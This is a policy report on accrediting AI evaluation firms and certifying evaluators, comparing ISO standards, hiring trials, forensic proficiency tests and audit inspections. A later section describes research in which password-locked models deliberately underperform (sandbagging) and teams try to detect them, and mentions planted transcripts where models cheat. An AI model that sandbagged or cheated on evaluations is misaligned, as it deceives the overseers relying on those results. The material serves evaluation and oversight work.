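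ENISA suggests several equivalent ways to qualify for a role. An auditor of a manufacturer's quality system could have a master's degree in cybersecurity and two years' practice as a junior auditor, or a bachelor's degree in a related field and six years' practice, including two as a junior auditor. ENISA's example for a penetration tester is a master's degree in computer science or electronics, training on specific equipment, and at least a year of on-the-job training that includes at least three relevant evaluations.

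ENISA is cautious about requiring cybersecurity degrees, because the field is fairly new and universities offer few chances to learn how to assess products. Both reasons apply even more strongly to frontier AI. ENISA also acknowledges that its description of testing skills needs much more detail, which it expects product standards to supply.

The same approach could work for a team that tests a model for biological risk. Everyone would need to be able to recognise a refusal, keep practice tasks separate from scored ones, and know when to stop an unsafe run. At least one person would need laboratory experience in virology, and another would need to be good at elicitation.

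### Accrediting a firm or its staff

The best reason to accredit organisations is that hardly anyone has all of these skills. Accreditation can also cover things that no individual controls, such as the sandbox, the logs, and who has the authority to stop a run. Even an excellent evaluator may do poor work if their firm gives them only two days and a grader that doesn't work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. An organisation that lacks some of this expertise can hire subcontractors or join a consortium. Under ISO/IEC 17025, however, a laboratory's accreditation can't cover work that it always leaves to others. Each member of a consortium could seek accreditation for the work it does itself.

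The paper also proposes an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. A firm could, for instance, be endorsed for cyber evaluations but not biological ones. This would suit government schemes that designate firms for limited kinds of work, and would make it harder for a firm to win contracts in one field on its reputation in another.

Under the proposal, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke a firm's accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, so some of the firms that might seek accreditation have helped to shape the proposal. Government would have final approval of the new body's standards, which would give outsiders a chance to object to any that favoured those firms.

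The main weakness of accrediting an organisation is that its staff can leave. Suppose a firm depends on four specialists, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves within a year is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. If its only virologist leaves a month after the firm receives a 12-month accreditation, the firm could advertise the accreditation for another 11 months without anyone who can do virology work.

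A virologist could take an individual certificate to their next job, but it wouldn't show whether the new employer had a safe sandbox or a competent engineer. The best arrangement is probably to accredit the firm for particular tests and have it name the people authorised to do each one. If everyone authorised to do a test left, the firm would have to stop offering it as accredited work until it had a qualified replacement. Customers should also ask which of the named people will work on their evaluation, because a firm could win accreditation with its best staff and then assign beginners.

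### How well these schemes would identify good evaluators

Assessors can observe real tests as part of accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, which makes it more informative than a review of CVs. The public descriptions of the CREST and Singapore schemes mention staff, methods and evidence, but not whether assessors watch a test from start to finish. Written methods and past reports, however good, wouldn't show how a team responds when a model fails in an unfamiliar way.

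Yearly renewal should help Singapore's scheme keep up with changes in AI, because each renewal can apply updated criteria. A year may still be too long for frontier work, since the UK institute's view of how many tokens a cyber test needs changed within about five months. Under ISO/IEC 17025, some accreditation bodies grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory update its methods without applying for approval each time. A frontier evaluator would need this flexibility, but would also have to validate each change. ENISA recommends checking, at every renewal, that an organisation has an effective process for managing its staff's competence over time. This is sensible because assessing current staff provides little evidence of how competent the organisation's staff will be a year later.

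There is no evidence yet that either AI scheme identifies better testers. Singapore named its first firms in October 2026 and CREST's were announced in November, so their accredited work has hardly begun. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of the quality of audits and auditors. For the CREST scheme, researchers could give the same flawed AI application to accredited and unaccredited firms and compare how many flaws each group finds.

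## Certifying individual evaluators

Accrediting a firm doesn't show which of its staff can do the work. Evaluation organisations mostly judge that when hiring, by having candidates do part of the job. Several certificates exist for people who govern or audit AI, but they seem to play little part in hiring evaluators.

### Hiring tests and work trials

METR usually puts candidates through some combination of a coding screen, take-home work tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. It pays them for the tests and the trial. A 2023 notice on its job board described a trial of one to four weeks as ideal (METR, 2026). Two days may be enough to see whether someone notices a bug in an unfamiliar transcript, but not to watch them run a whole evaluation.

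The AI Security Institute gives technical applicants one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. Subject specialists discuss their take-home exercise with one of the institute's experts, which makes it harder for them to pass off someone else's work, or a model's, as their own.

The job advertisements show what these employers look for:

- **Engineering and care.** METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists software engineering, speed and attention to detail, including the ability to "spot bugs in transcripts". Research judgement and good writing are extras.
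- **Scientific judgement.** The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* describes someone who can tell when a model's output is scientifically meaningful and when it only sounds plausible. A PhD is one way to qualify, and equivalent practical experience is another.
- **Practice at attacking systems.** The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Security researcher* accepts experience in any one of several areas, such as penetration testing, designing cyber ranges or hunting for software bugs.

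None of the three mentions a certificate in AI governance or audit. None lists statistics as a requirement either, though the virologist must be able to spot confounders and weak proxies.

In these tests, experienced evaluators judge real work, which few certificates involve. But the employer keeps the results, so a candidate who narrowly misses a job at METR can't show the score to anyone else. A new firm without an experienced evaluator also can't easily set or mark such a test.

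Newcomers can learn some evaluation skills in short programs. ARENA, a several-week bootcamp in London, teaches machine-learning engineering and covers designing evaluations and running them with Inspect. MATS pairs trainees with working researchers. Both are designed to teach, so completing one is weaker evidence of skill than passing an independent test.

### A small pool of evaluators

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that a lack of people limits its growth more than a lack of money. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, relayed her comments to Business Insider. METR then had 35 staff, offered salaries of up to $503,000 and wanted to grow to many times that size. The six METR employees who now have staff-like access at Anthropic would be about a sixth of that workforce.

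New laws could increase demand for evaluators much faster than supply. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the right skills for a strong system of independent verification, such as one proposed in Massachusetts. Training more of them may take longer than many people realise. METR acknowledges in its advertisement that it doesn't yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require.

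Nobody has a good count of qualified evaluators. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, found that the available sources were often outdated or unreliable. It also says senior people are scarce. A certificate for beginners wouldn't fix that shortage, because beginners need experienced people to supervise them.

A certificate could help people from related fields become evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes universities as a large source of potential auditors. An experienced microbiologist, for example, has much of the necessary subject knowledge but no record of testing models, and a good exam would let them show they had learnt the rest.

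More evaluators wouldn't remove every bottleneck. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. Under these limits, even a certified evaluator would have to stop elicitation early.

### What ISO/IEC 17024 requires

In March 2026, ISO/IEC published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. The standard distinguishes qualification (demonstrated education, training or work experience) from competence (the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results). The EU code's "indicative qualifications" are mostly evidence of qualification in this sense. An examination under the standard has to measure competence, and it can be written, oral, practical or observational.

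A certification body needs a scheme that sets out the competence a particular kind of work requires and how to assess it. The resulting certificate covers specific jobs, roles or functions. "AI evaluator" is probably too broad, because a virologist who designs tests and an engineer who runs them need very different skills. "Running and interpreting cyber capability tests" would be more workable.

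Before writing a scheme, the body has to find out what people in the job do. The 2012 edition required bodies to carry out this job analysis, keep it up to date, and check periodically that their exams were fair, valid and reliable. A reliable exam gives a candidate much the same result with a different examiner or a different version of the exam. The main changes that ISO/IEC list for 2026 concern definitions, the use of AI and standard wording, so these duties probably remain.

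Both duties would be difficult in this field. According to METR's advertisement, its best-known measure, the time horizon, is close to its limit, and METR has recently begun to measure how models tend to behave and how easily people can monitor them. A job analysis done a year earlier could have missed part of the current job.

The small number of candidates makes reliability hard to check. Suppose 40 people a year sit an exam, 20 take each of two versions, and about half pass. The standard error of the difference between the two pass rates is √(2 × 0.25/20), or about 16 percentage points. One version could have a pass rate 30 points higher by chance, so the certification body would need several years of results to show that the versions were equally hard.

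Certified people must keep meeting the requirements, and the standard includes a process for recertification. It also requires examiners to be competent to conduct and score any exam that calls for judgement, so the first scheme for evaluators would draw its examiners from the same small pool as its candidates. ISO/IEC acknowledge that other forms of qualification sometimes suit a job better than certification.

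### Existing AI certificates

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a certificate called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. In 2025 its exam had 100 multiple-choice questions and no prerequisites. The syllabus covered the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, and the governance of AI development and use. Holders renew the certificate every two years, mainly by recording hours of further education.

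In 2025, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold an auditing qualification, such as ISACA's CISA. They answer 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Holders report continuing education every year.

Britain also has a register that relies on documents. Under the Institute of Science and Technology's *Guidance and Standards for AI Practitioner Competence and Commitment* (2023), applicants submit a CV, certificates, a record of professional development and the names of two referees, and the listed steps don't include an exam. Even applicants at the lowest of the three levels are expected to test and validate models "in multiple ways", but the evidence for this comes from the applicants and people who know them.

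The table compares these credentials with the OSCP, a practical exam for penetration testers.

| Credential | Elicitation | Engineering | Threat knowledge | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP governance certificate | Not tested | Questions about managing AI development | Questions about AI risks in general | Little, if any |
| ISACA audit certificate | Not tested | Questions about AI operations | Questions about threats to AI systems | Some questions on audit testing and sampling |
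| Institute of Science and Technology register | Not tested | Documents and references | Not tested | Documents and references |
| OSCP | Not tested | Live use of attack tools | Live attacks on practice machines, cyber only | Not tested |

The two multiple-choice certificates could help someone who audits a developer's compliance with the Illinois Act. A candidate might have to pick the right person to approve a release, or recognise a gap in a company's records. Neither exam has candidates run a model or read a failed transcript. Knowing about threats to an AI system, such as data poisoning, is also different from knowing how someone could use the system to make a weapon.

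Multiple-choice questions also test knowledge that AI models now supply easily. An invigilator can stop candidates from consulting a model during the exam, but they can consult one at work. Knowing when to distrust the model's answer is more valuable, and harder to test with multiple-choice questions.

### Practical exams in penetration testing

Penetration testing offers a better precedent for testing live skill. OSCP candidates have just under 24 hours to find and exploit weaknesses in a set of practice machines, then another 24 hours to write a report documenting how they did it. Since late 2024, candidates who pass have also received OSCP+, a version of the certificate that expires after three years.

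The UK government requires both exams for individual security testers and approval of their firms. Under its CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test the systems of public bodies and critical infrastructure. A suitably qualified team leader must run the work. Testers have traditionally qualified through practical exams on purpose-built networks, and need security clearance. CHECK therefore assesses skill and trustworthiness separately, which would suit AI evaluators who handle classified threats.

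An exam for evaluators would be harder to mark than one for penetration testers. A penetration tester who gets into a machine has plainly succeeded, and the examiner knows that a way in exists. When an evaluator reports that a model can't do something, the examiner can tell whether the report is right only if someone has established the true answer in advance.

AI has also complicated the security exams. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK institute's hardest practice network for about $50, so a candidate with unrestricted use of such a model might pass a simpler exam without much skill. Banning AI would keep the exam a test of the candidate's own hacking ability but make it less like the job. Evaluators use AI agents to read transcripts, so their exam should probably let candidates do the same and include cases where the agents are wrong.

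### Whether certified people do better work

Some of the best evidence on certification comes from medicine. Norcini, Lipner and Kimball (2002) studied patients treated for heart attacks in Pennsylvania and found 19% lower mortality among patients of board-certified doctors, after adjusting for other differences. More capable doctors may have been more likely to seek certification, so the exam itself may not have caused any of the difference.

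Gray and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2024) compared newly trained hospital doctors by their exam scores. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). If 35 in every 1,000 patients would otherwise die in that time, that is about three fewer deaths per 1,000. Several of the researchers worked for the board that runs the exam.

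Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of their training showed no clear link with patients' deaths. This is evidence against the view that watching people work is always better than a written test. But these supervisors knew the trainees and may have been reluctant to mark them down. In Japan's surgical exam, the judges don't know who is operating. An exam for AI evaluators could test settled knowledge with a written paper and have assessors mark practical work without seeing the candidate's name or employer.

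Mandatory licences have a weaker record. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies and usually raised prices. But Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimate that early twentieth-century US laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by about 7%.

A licence seems most likely to help where some practitioners are dangerously bad and clients can't tell which. Frontier evaluation may be moving towards that situation. The few established organisations select their staff carefully, but laws that require audits will attract firms that don't, and the public can't tell a skilled evaluator's reassuring report from an unskilled one's.

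### The debate in *Going pro?*

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 practitioners and experts whether AI assurance should become a profession. Their report, *Going pro?*, came from CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. It covers AI assurance in general, from audits of hiring software to evaluations of frontier models, so its findings apply only partly to people who test for dangerous capabilities.

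Nearly all the interviewees thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. It could show clients that a practitioner met a common standard and filter out people who lacked basic skills. Several said the field first had to agree on what a competent person can do. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but not on how much of each. That list suits a compliance auditor better than a frontier evaluator, who needs less legal fluency and much more skill in elicitation.

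Interviewees disagreed about who should issue certificates, and many suggested their own organisation. A training company that certifies its own students has a reason to pass them. Most interviewees wanted governments or national accreditation bodies to be involved, and two wanted regulators to act against people who violated professional norms. An issuer can withdraw a certificate for misconduct, which is an advantage over a degree.

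Some objections concern what clients can infer from a certificate. One interviewee said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to know which are which. Experienced evaluators may also see no reason to apply, and if only newcomers hold the certificate, clients could come to see it as a sign of inexperience.

A general certificate may also encourage people to work outside their competence. Groves and colleagues describe a practitioner who wrongly assumes that general training is enough to assess AI in a specialised sector. In frontier evaluation, a cyber specialist with an "AI evaluator" certificate might similarly approve a biological test that covers the wrong step.

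They recommend modular tracks, so that people can show which specialisms they know, and one interviewee proposed different levels for beginners and experienced staff. This seems sensible for frontier work too, though each track would have very few candidates. Modular tracks wouldn't settle how detailed the requirements should be. Clients learn little from a certificate whose requirements are too general, but requirements tied to current methods soon go out of date.

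### A "Certified Evaluation Professional"

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a credential with this name, modelled on IAPP's governance certificate. Holders would have to recertify periodically and could specialise by sector or region. An accreditation body would check the organisation that issued the credential. A firm's designation as an IVO would depend on its staff holding current certificates.

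According to the paper, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet, but experienced evaluators should be able to show that they can design an evaluation, apply methods, interpret results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. The last ability is especially useful because it guards against treating a few failures as proof that a model is safe.

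IAPP's certificate is a reasonable model for renewals and administration, but a poor one for the exam. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to take independent tests of how they perform on real tasks. If a legislature adopted the credential without those tests, a multiple-choice exam could become the entry requirement for testing frontier models.

Making a firm's designation depend on certified staff could also shrink the already small pool of evaluators, because people who have spent years evaluating models may not want to sit an exam designed by others. Letting firms submit past evaluations instead during a transition period would reduce this risk.

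### A common floor and its costs

Suppose 100 people apply for evaluation work and 30 of them can do it well. The table compares two hypothetical exams.

| | Easier written exam | Harder practical exam |
|---|---|---|
| Share of able candidates who pass | 90% | 80% |
| Share of other candidates who pass | 50% | 10% |
| Able people certified | 27 | 24 |
| Others certified | 35 | 7 |
| Chance that a certified person is able | 44% | 77% |

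The written exam raises the chance of choosing an able person from 30% to 44%, so a client who treated the certificate as proof of skill would still be wrong more than half the time. Misunderstandings about certification are common. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of people wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale.

The practical exam gives much better information but fails six able people instead of three. If the certificate is voluntary, those six can still find work through hiring tests or their past results. If the law requires it, the field loses a fifth of its able candidates, at least until they resit. For now, the shortage of evaluators is a strong reason to keep personal certificates voluntary.

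Exams also change what people study. Once a certificate affects pay, courses will teach whatever the exam covers, and candidates may practise on old tasks until they recognise the planted faults. Evaluators face the same problem when a model has trained on the test questions. Examiners likewise need tasks that candidates haven't seen, and these take scarce experts a long time to write.

Certification would mainly benefit newcomers and small firms. Someone who has never worked at METR or a government institute could prove their skill without knowing anyone there. An open exam could also bring in people from outside the social circles that many evaluators share with developers' staff, but only if the examiners accepted sound methods that differed from their own.

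### Observation, renewal and evidence

Hiring trials do far better than the existing AI certificates on the first of the three questions, whether assessors observe real work. A certification body could copy these trials, but if each candidate took three days of an assessor's time, 200 candidates would need 600 days, or nearly three assessors working full-time for a year. The field is small (METR had 35 staff), so this would take experienced people away from testing models.

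The current certificates have weak renewal requirements. A holder can attend 20 hours of talks on AI regulation without learning that newer models need larger token budgets. A short practical task each year, using a recent model, would be better evidence that the holder had kept up. The written part of the exam could remain valid for longer.

There is little public evidence that any AI certificate identifies better evaluators. Employers could begin by comparing scores on hiring tests with the quality of later work, though only for the people they hired. A certification body could run a simpler check before launching an exam by giving it to both experienced evaluators and beginners. If the experienced group did no better, the exam would need changing before anyone relied on it.

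## Testing evaluators on known answers and inspecting their work

Medical and forensic laboratories check their work with proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends out samples whose contents it already knows. An exam for AI evaluators could similarly use models with known abilities. Financial regulators also review audits that a firm has finished. Either approach would assess an evaluator's work directly instead of relying on degrees and certificates.

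### Proficiency tests in laboratories

ISO/IEC 17043 is the standard for organisations that run these tests. In a typical round, the organiser might prepare blood with a known amount of lead, send a portion to each of 50 laboratories, and compare their results with the true figure. The organiser often reports each error as a z-score, the error divided by a standard deviation that the scheme has set. A score within 2 of zero is satisfactory, one more than 3 from zero is a failure, and one in between is a warning.

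An organiser could mark a capability score in the same way. For example, a password-locked model might break into 60 of 100 practice servers when given its password, but only 45 when an evaluator has to work without it. If the scheme's standard deviation is 6 points, the evaluator's z-score is −2.5, and they receive a warning for under-elicitation.

When a test asks for yes-or-no answers, the organiser needs to count missed cases and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide that one kind of mistake is far more common. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs that came from different people and wrongly ruled out a match for 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same person.

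Those examiners knew they were in a study, and people tend to be more careful when they know they are being studied. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone had methadone clinics send prepared samples to 13 laboratories as though they came from patients. Depending on the laboratory, 11% to 94% of the samples containing barbiturates came back with the wrong result. The laboratories did better on samples they knew were tests. Drug testing has changed a great deal since then, but evaluators still have a reason to read transcripts more carefully than usual when they expect an examiner to read them too.

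Hiding the tests takes effort, but the Houston Forensic Science Center does it routinely by making up evidence for imaginary cases and submitting it through the normal channels. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2020) report in *Implementation of a blind quality control program in a forensic laboratory* that the center's analysts completed 901 such samples between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests.

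### Hidden tests for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take proficiency tests too, from a provider that meets ISO/IEC 17043. Where feasible, the provider would mix the tests into routine work so that evaluators couldn't tell which cases were real. This would show whether the skill they show in an exam carries over into their daily work.

A whole model planted as a test would be hard to disguise. Houston's analysts handle a steady flow of similar cases, whereas a frontier evaluator tests only a few models, each with a contract and a launch date. The developer would have to take part in the deception, and the evaluator would lose weeks it could have spent on a real model. Evaluators with access to the developer's internal systems might also notice that nobody was preparing to release the model.

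Smaller tests would be easier to hide from the evaluator. An organiser could add 20 transcripts to an ordinary batch, knowing that the model cheated in some of them and that a tool broke in others, and count how many of these faults the evaluator reported. This would test how well the evaluator reads transcripts, but not how well they draw out a model's abilities.

Kalkar and colleagues also point out that someone can apply a method properly even when the method doesn't support the conclusion. If every evaluator learns to run the same flawed biology test, they could all pass an exam on it.

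### Finding out which models are underperforming

An organiser can test elicitation by training a model to have a hidden property and asking evaluators to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) did this with models that deliberately scored below their real ability, which is called sandbagging. The researchers, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, wanted to know whether current methods could detect sandbagging before a future model did it on a test that mattered.

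One team of three or four people prepared five models and a set of tests. A second team of the same size had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. It could compare the models with a weaker one that it knew to be harmless. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers.

The organisers could be sure of the right answers because each underperforming model scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a password. The rules required this improvement to be repeatable and statistically significant, and the password couldn't contain any help with the questions.

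The investigators had a practice round and then a final game, which had two phases with the same five models. In the second phase, they could also train the models.

| Round | Time allowed (person-hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, with simpler models | 40 | Missed one of the two underperforming models |
| Final, without training the models | 160 | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Final, with training allowed | 80 | Classified 2 of 5 models correctly |

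In the first phase of the final, the team missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which had odd habits that made them look suspicious. According to Taylor and colleagues, earlier blind exercises, including one by Marks and colleagues in 2025, had not let organisers design harmless models to provoke false alarms. Including harmless models makes the exercise a much better test of evaluators, because otherwise an evaluator who flagged every model would get full marks.

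Training worked best. When the investigators trained each underperforming model on a single correct answer from the test, its full ability came back. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That ambiguity is acceptable to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, but not to one who has to say whether it was hiding something.

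The results don't show that this team was incompetent. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five models would get one or none right about 19% of the time, and two or fewer right half the time. Only one team took part, so we can't tell whether another would have done better. The low scores may be mostly due to the methods available in 2025. To distinguish good evaluators from poor ones, an organiser needs cases that experienced people usually solve and beginners usually don't. The simpler models from the practice round may be closer to that level of difficulty.

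### Setting a pass mark

Suppose a test has 10 cases and an evaluator needs 8 correct answers to pass. If the evaluator is right with probability *p* on each case, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum of C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) for *k* = 8, 9 and 10, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 10. At 90% accuracy, the three terms are 19.4%, 38.7% and 34.9%, which add up to 93%. Doubling the number of cases separates strong evaluators from weak ones more clearly:

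| Evaluator's accuracy | Chance of passing with 8 of 10 | Chance of passing with 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |

A 17% pass rate for weak evaluators matters when many candidates are weak. If 30 of 100 candidates are right 90% of the time and the other 70 are right 60% of the time, about 28 strong candidates and 12 weak ones will pass the shorter test. Retakes make this worse. A candidate with 60% accuracy who can try three times, with new cases each time, has a 42% chance of passing at least once.

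The mix of cases matters as much as the pass mark. If 8 of the 10 models were dangerous, a candidate could pass by calling all of them dangerous. The organiser could use five dangerous and five harmless models and require at least four correct answers in each group, so that anyone who always gives the same answer would fail. An evaluator with 90% accuracy in both groups would then pass 84% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy would pass 11% of the time.

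These figures hold only if the cases are independent. If the organiser made all the dangerous models in the same way, evaluators who knew the right technique would solve every case and the rest would solve none. The test would then provide little more information than a single case.

### Cost, leaks and realism

Taylor and colleagues' final game allowed 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, a ten-model test would take one person 12 working weeks. Few organisations could spare an experienced evaluator for that long, especially when developers sometimes give them only days with a real model. The organiser also needs people from the same small pool of evaluators to build and check the models, and those people can't then take the test.

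An organiser could spread the cost by giving each evaluator a few cases a year. But at three a year, collecting ten results would take more than three years, and by then the early ones might be a poor guide to the evaluator's current skill. Shorter cases would help, but would leave out some of the long, uncertain work that makes elicitation difficult.

Leaks would quickly spoil a test, because a candidate who has heard what is wrong with a model doesn't need to find it. Taylor and colleagues published their models, which lets other researchers practise on them and repeat the experiment but makes the models unsuitable for a future exam. An exam body would have to keep its models secret and replace them often. It could publish each set after retiring it, so that outsiders could check whether the answers and marking were fair.

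It is also unclear whether finding a planted property predicts success with a natural one. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their models, which might make it harder to find than underperformance that arises by accident. A real model might also reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. But planted underperformance may be easier to remove by training, and a real model might adapt to the evaluator's efforts. Both underperforming models in the final came from one older open-weight model, Llama 3.3, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike many assessments of dangerous abilities.

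Some planted faults are more realistic than others. A broken tool or a grader that accepts the wrong answer is the same fault whether someone introduced it deliberately or by mistake, so results from tests of finding such faults should carry over fairly well to ordinary work. The doubt about realism applies mainly to models that conceal something.

### Joint tests by government institutes

When nobody knows the right answer, organisers can still compare evaluators with one another. The international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) has run several joint tests that allow a limited comparison.

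In the first exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members documented and compared their methods and discussed how the differences affected results. They also tested the same model with two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The network's first lesson was that small differences in method can have a large effect. In the second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, the network (2025) compared AI graders with human ones and studied how results changed between languages.

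*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for the third exercise, in which institutes from eight countries and the European Commission ran tests. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. Only three members ran the hacking evaluations, including the Commission's own AI Office, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025).

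The hacking teams used two models, E and F, and varied one setting at a time. On InterCode, a set of 79 mostly easier challenges, a change of prompt moved the average success rate by up to 6 points:

| Prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| With an instruction to reason step by step | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning and a worked example | 62.8% | 50.8% |

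The gap between the models therefore ranged from about 6 to 12 points, although some of the variation may be due to chance. An institute that chose the second prompt would have reported a much smaller difference than one that chose the third. Other settings also affected the models differently. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and Model E did best at about 0.85 to 1, while Model F did best at 0.55, the lowest value tested.

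Results also varied between attempts at the same challenge. Model F solved 45 of the 79 challenges on some attempts but not others, and Model E had mixed results on 39. Two teams that each tried every challenge once would have disagreed about many of them without either making a mistake. After about five attempts per challenge, further attempts did little to reduce the uncertainty in the overall score.

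Members planned these variations together, so the exercise shows how much particular choices matter but not how much independent institutes would disagree. Measuring that disagreement would require giving several teams the same model and question, letting them choose their own prompts and tools, and having them report without seeing one another's results.

Agreement between teams wouldn't prove them right, either. An automated search of the InterCode transcripts flagged a problem with internet access in almost all of about 40 hard challenges. Several institutes using those challenges with the same faulty set-up could have reported the same low score. Teams could also share an assumption that later proves wrong. The third exercise found that the models it tested benefited little from using more than 1 million tokens, but by March 2026 newer models did benefit on some tasks.

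The work on fraud and leaks was harder to mark. In one kind of task, a user asks an agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave out that tweet or ask the user what to do. Other cases are less clear. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), who followed up this work, warn that automated and human graders may disagree because they judge a task and its context differently. A proficiency test should exclude such cases unless the organiser can defend one answer as correct, because otherwise it will mark people down for disagreeing with whoever wrote the key.

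### How the PCAOB inspects audits

Inspectors can check real work without planting cases. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), reviews parts of completed audits. Part I.A of its inspection reports lists the most serious findings, where the firm hadn't gathered enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion.

Firms that audit more than 100 public companies have an inspection every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the four largest firms, known as the Big Four, has changed a lot:

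| Inspection year | Big Four audits with a deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The accountants who sign these audits have passed exams and hold licences, and their firms are registered with the PCAOB. Entry requirements may keep out the least competent people, but they don't guarantee that each piece of work is sound. A legislature that licensed AI evaluators should expect to need inspections too.

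The PCAOB chooses many audits because they seem risky, so the 39% deficiency rate isn't an estimate for all audits. In most cases, a deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. That report found deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits, while the PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG found them in 8 of 64. Even if those audits were random samples, two equally good firms would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five.

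The sharp fall in 2025 might overstate how much audits improved. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that improvement would normally slow as the rate approached zero, but here it sped up. Ellis's *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (2026) reports that the board's leadership was replaced and its budget was cut within the past year, under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate. The firms may have improved, the inspectors may have become more lenient, or both.

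In the same round of inspections, two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33%, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. These rates are some evidence against the inspectors having been lenient with every firm. A second team could test for leniency better by inspecting some of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings.

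### Inspecting a finished model evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues propose similar checks for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The body that designates IVOs would examine a random sample of evaluations, plus high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. It would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the IVO would have to pay for further analysis or testing. An IVO with serious or repeated deficiencies couldn't take new work while the body reviewed its status.

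For a capability test, an inspector would begin with the transcripts. Suppose the evaluator misread 10% of the model's failures, for example by treating refusals as inability. An inspector who read 30 randomly chosen failed runs would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one of these mistakes, though only a skilled inspector would recognise it.

The inspector could also rerun a few tasks with a better prompt or a larger budget, if the developer had kept that version of the model and would give access to it. A law requiring inspections would therefore need to make developers keep old model versions and evaluators keep their records.

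Inspectors of AI evaluations also have much less to check the work against than PCAOB inspectors, who can compare an audit with detailed auditing standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. For that risk, an inspector has to judge an argument instead of checking compliance with a rule. Cotra's objection is weaker for simpler matters, such as whether an evaluator counted refusals correctly.

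### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR has already reviewed this kind of argument for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The argument depends on a chain of eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden problems less likely. A reviewer has to judge how well the evidence supports each claim and how much weaker the conclusion would be if one were false.

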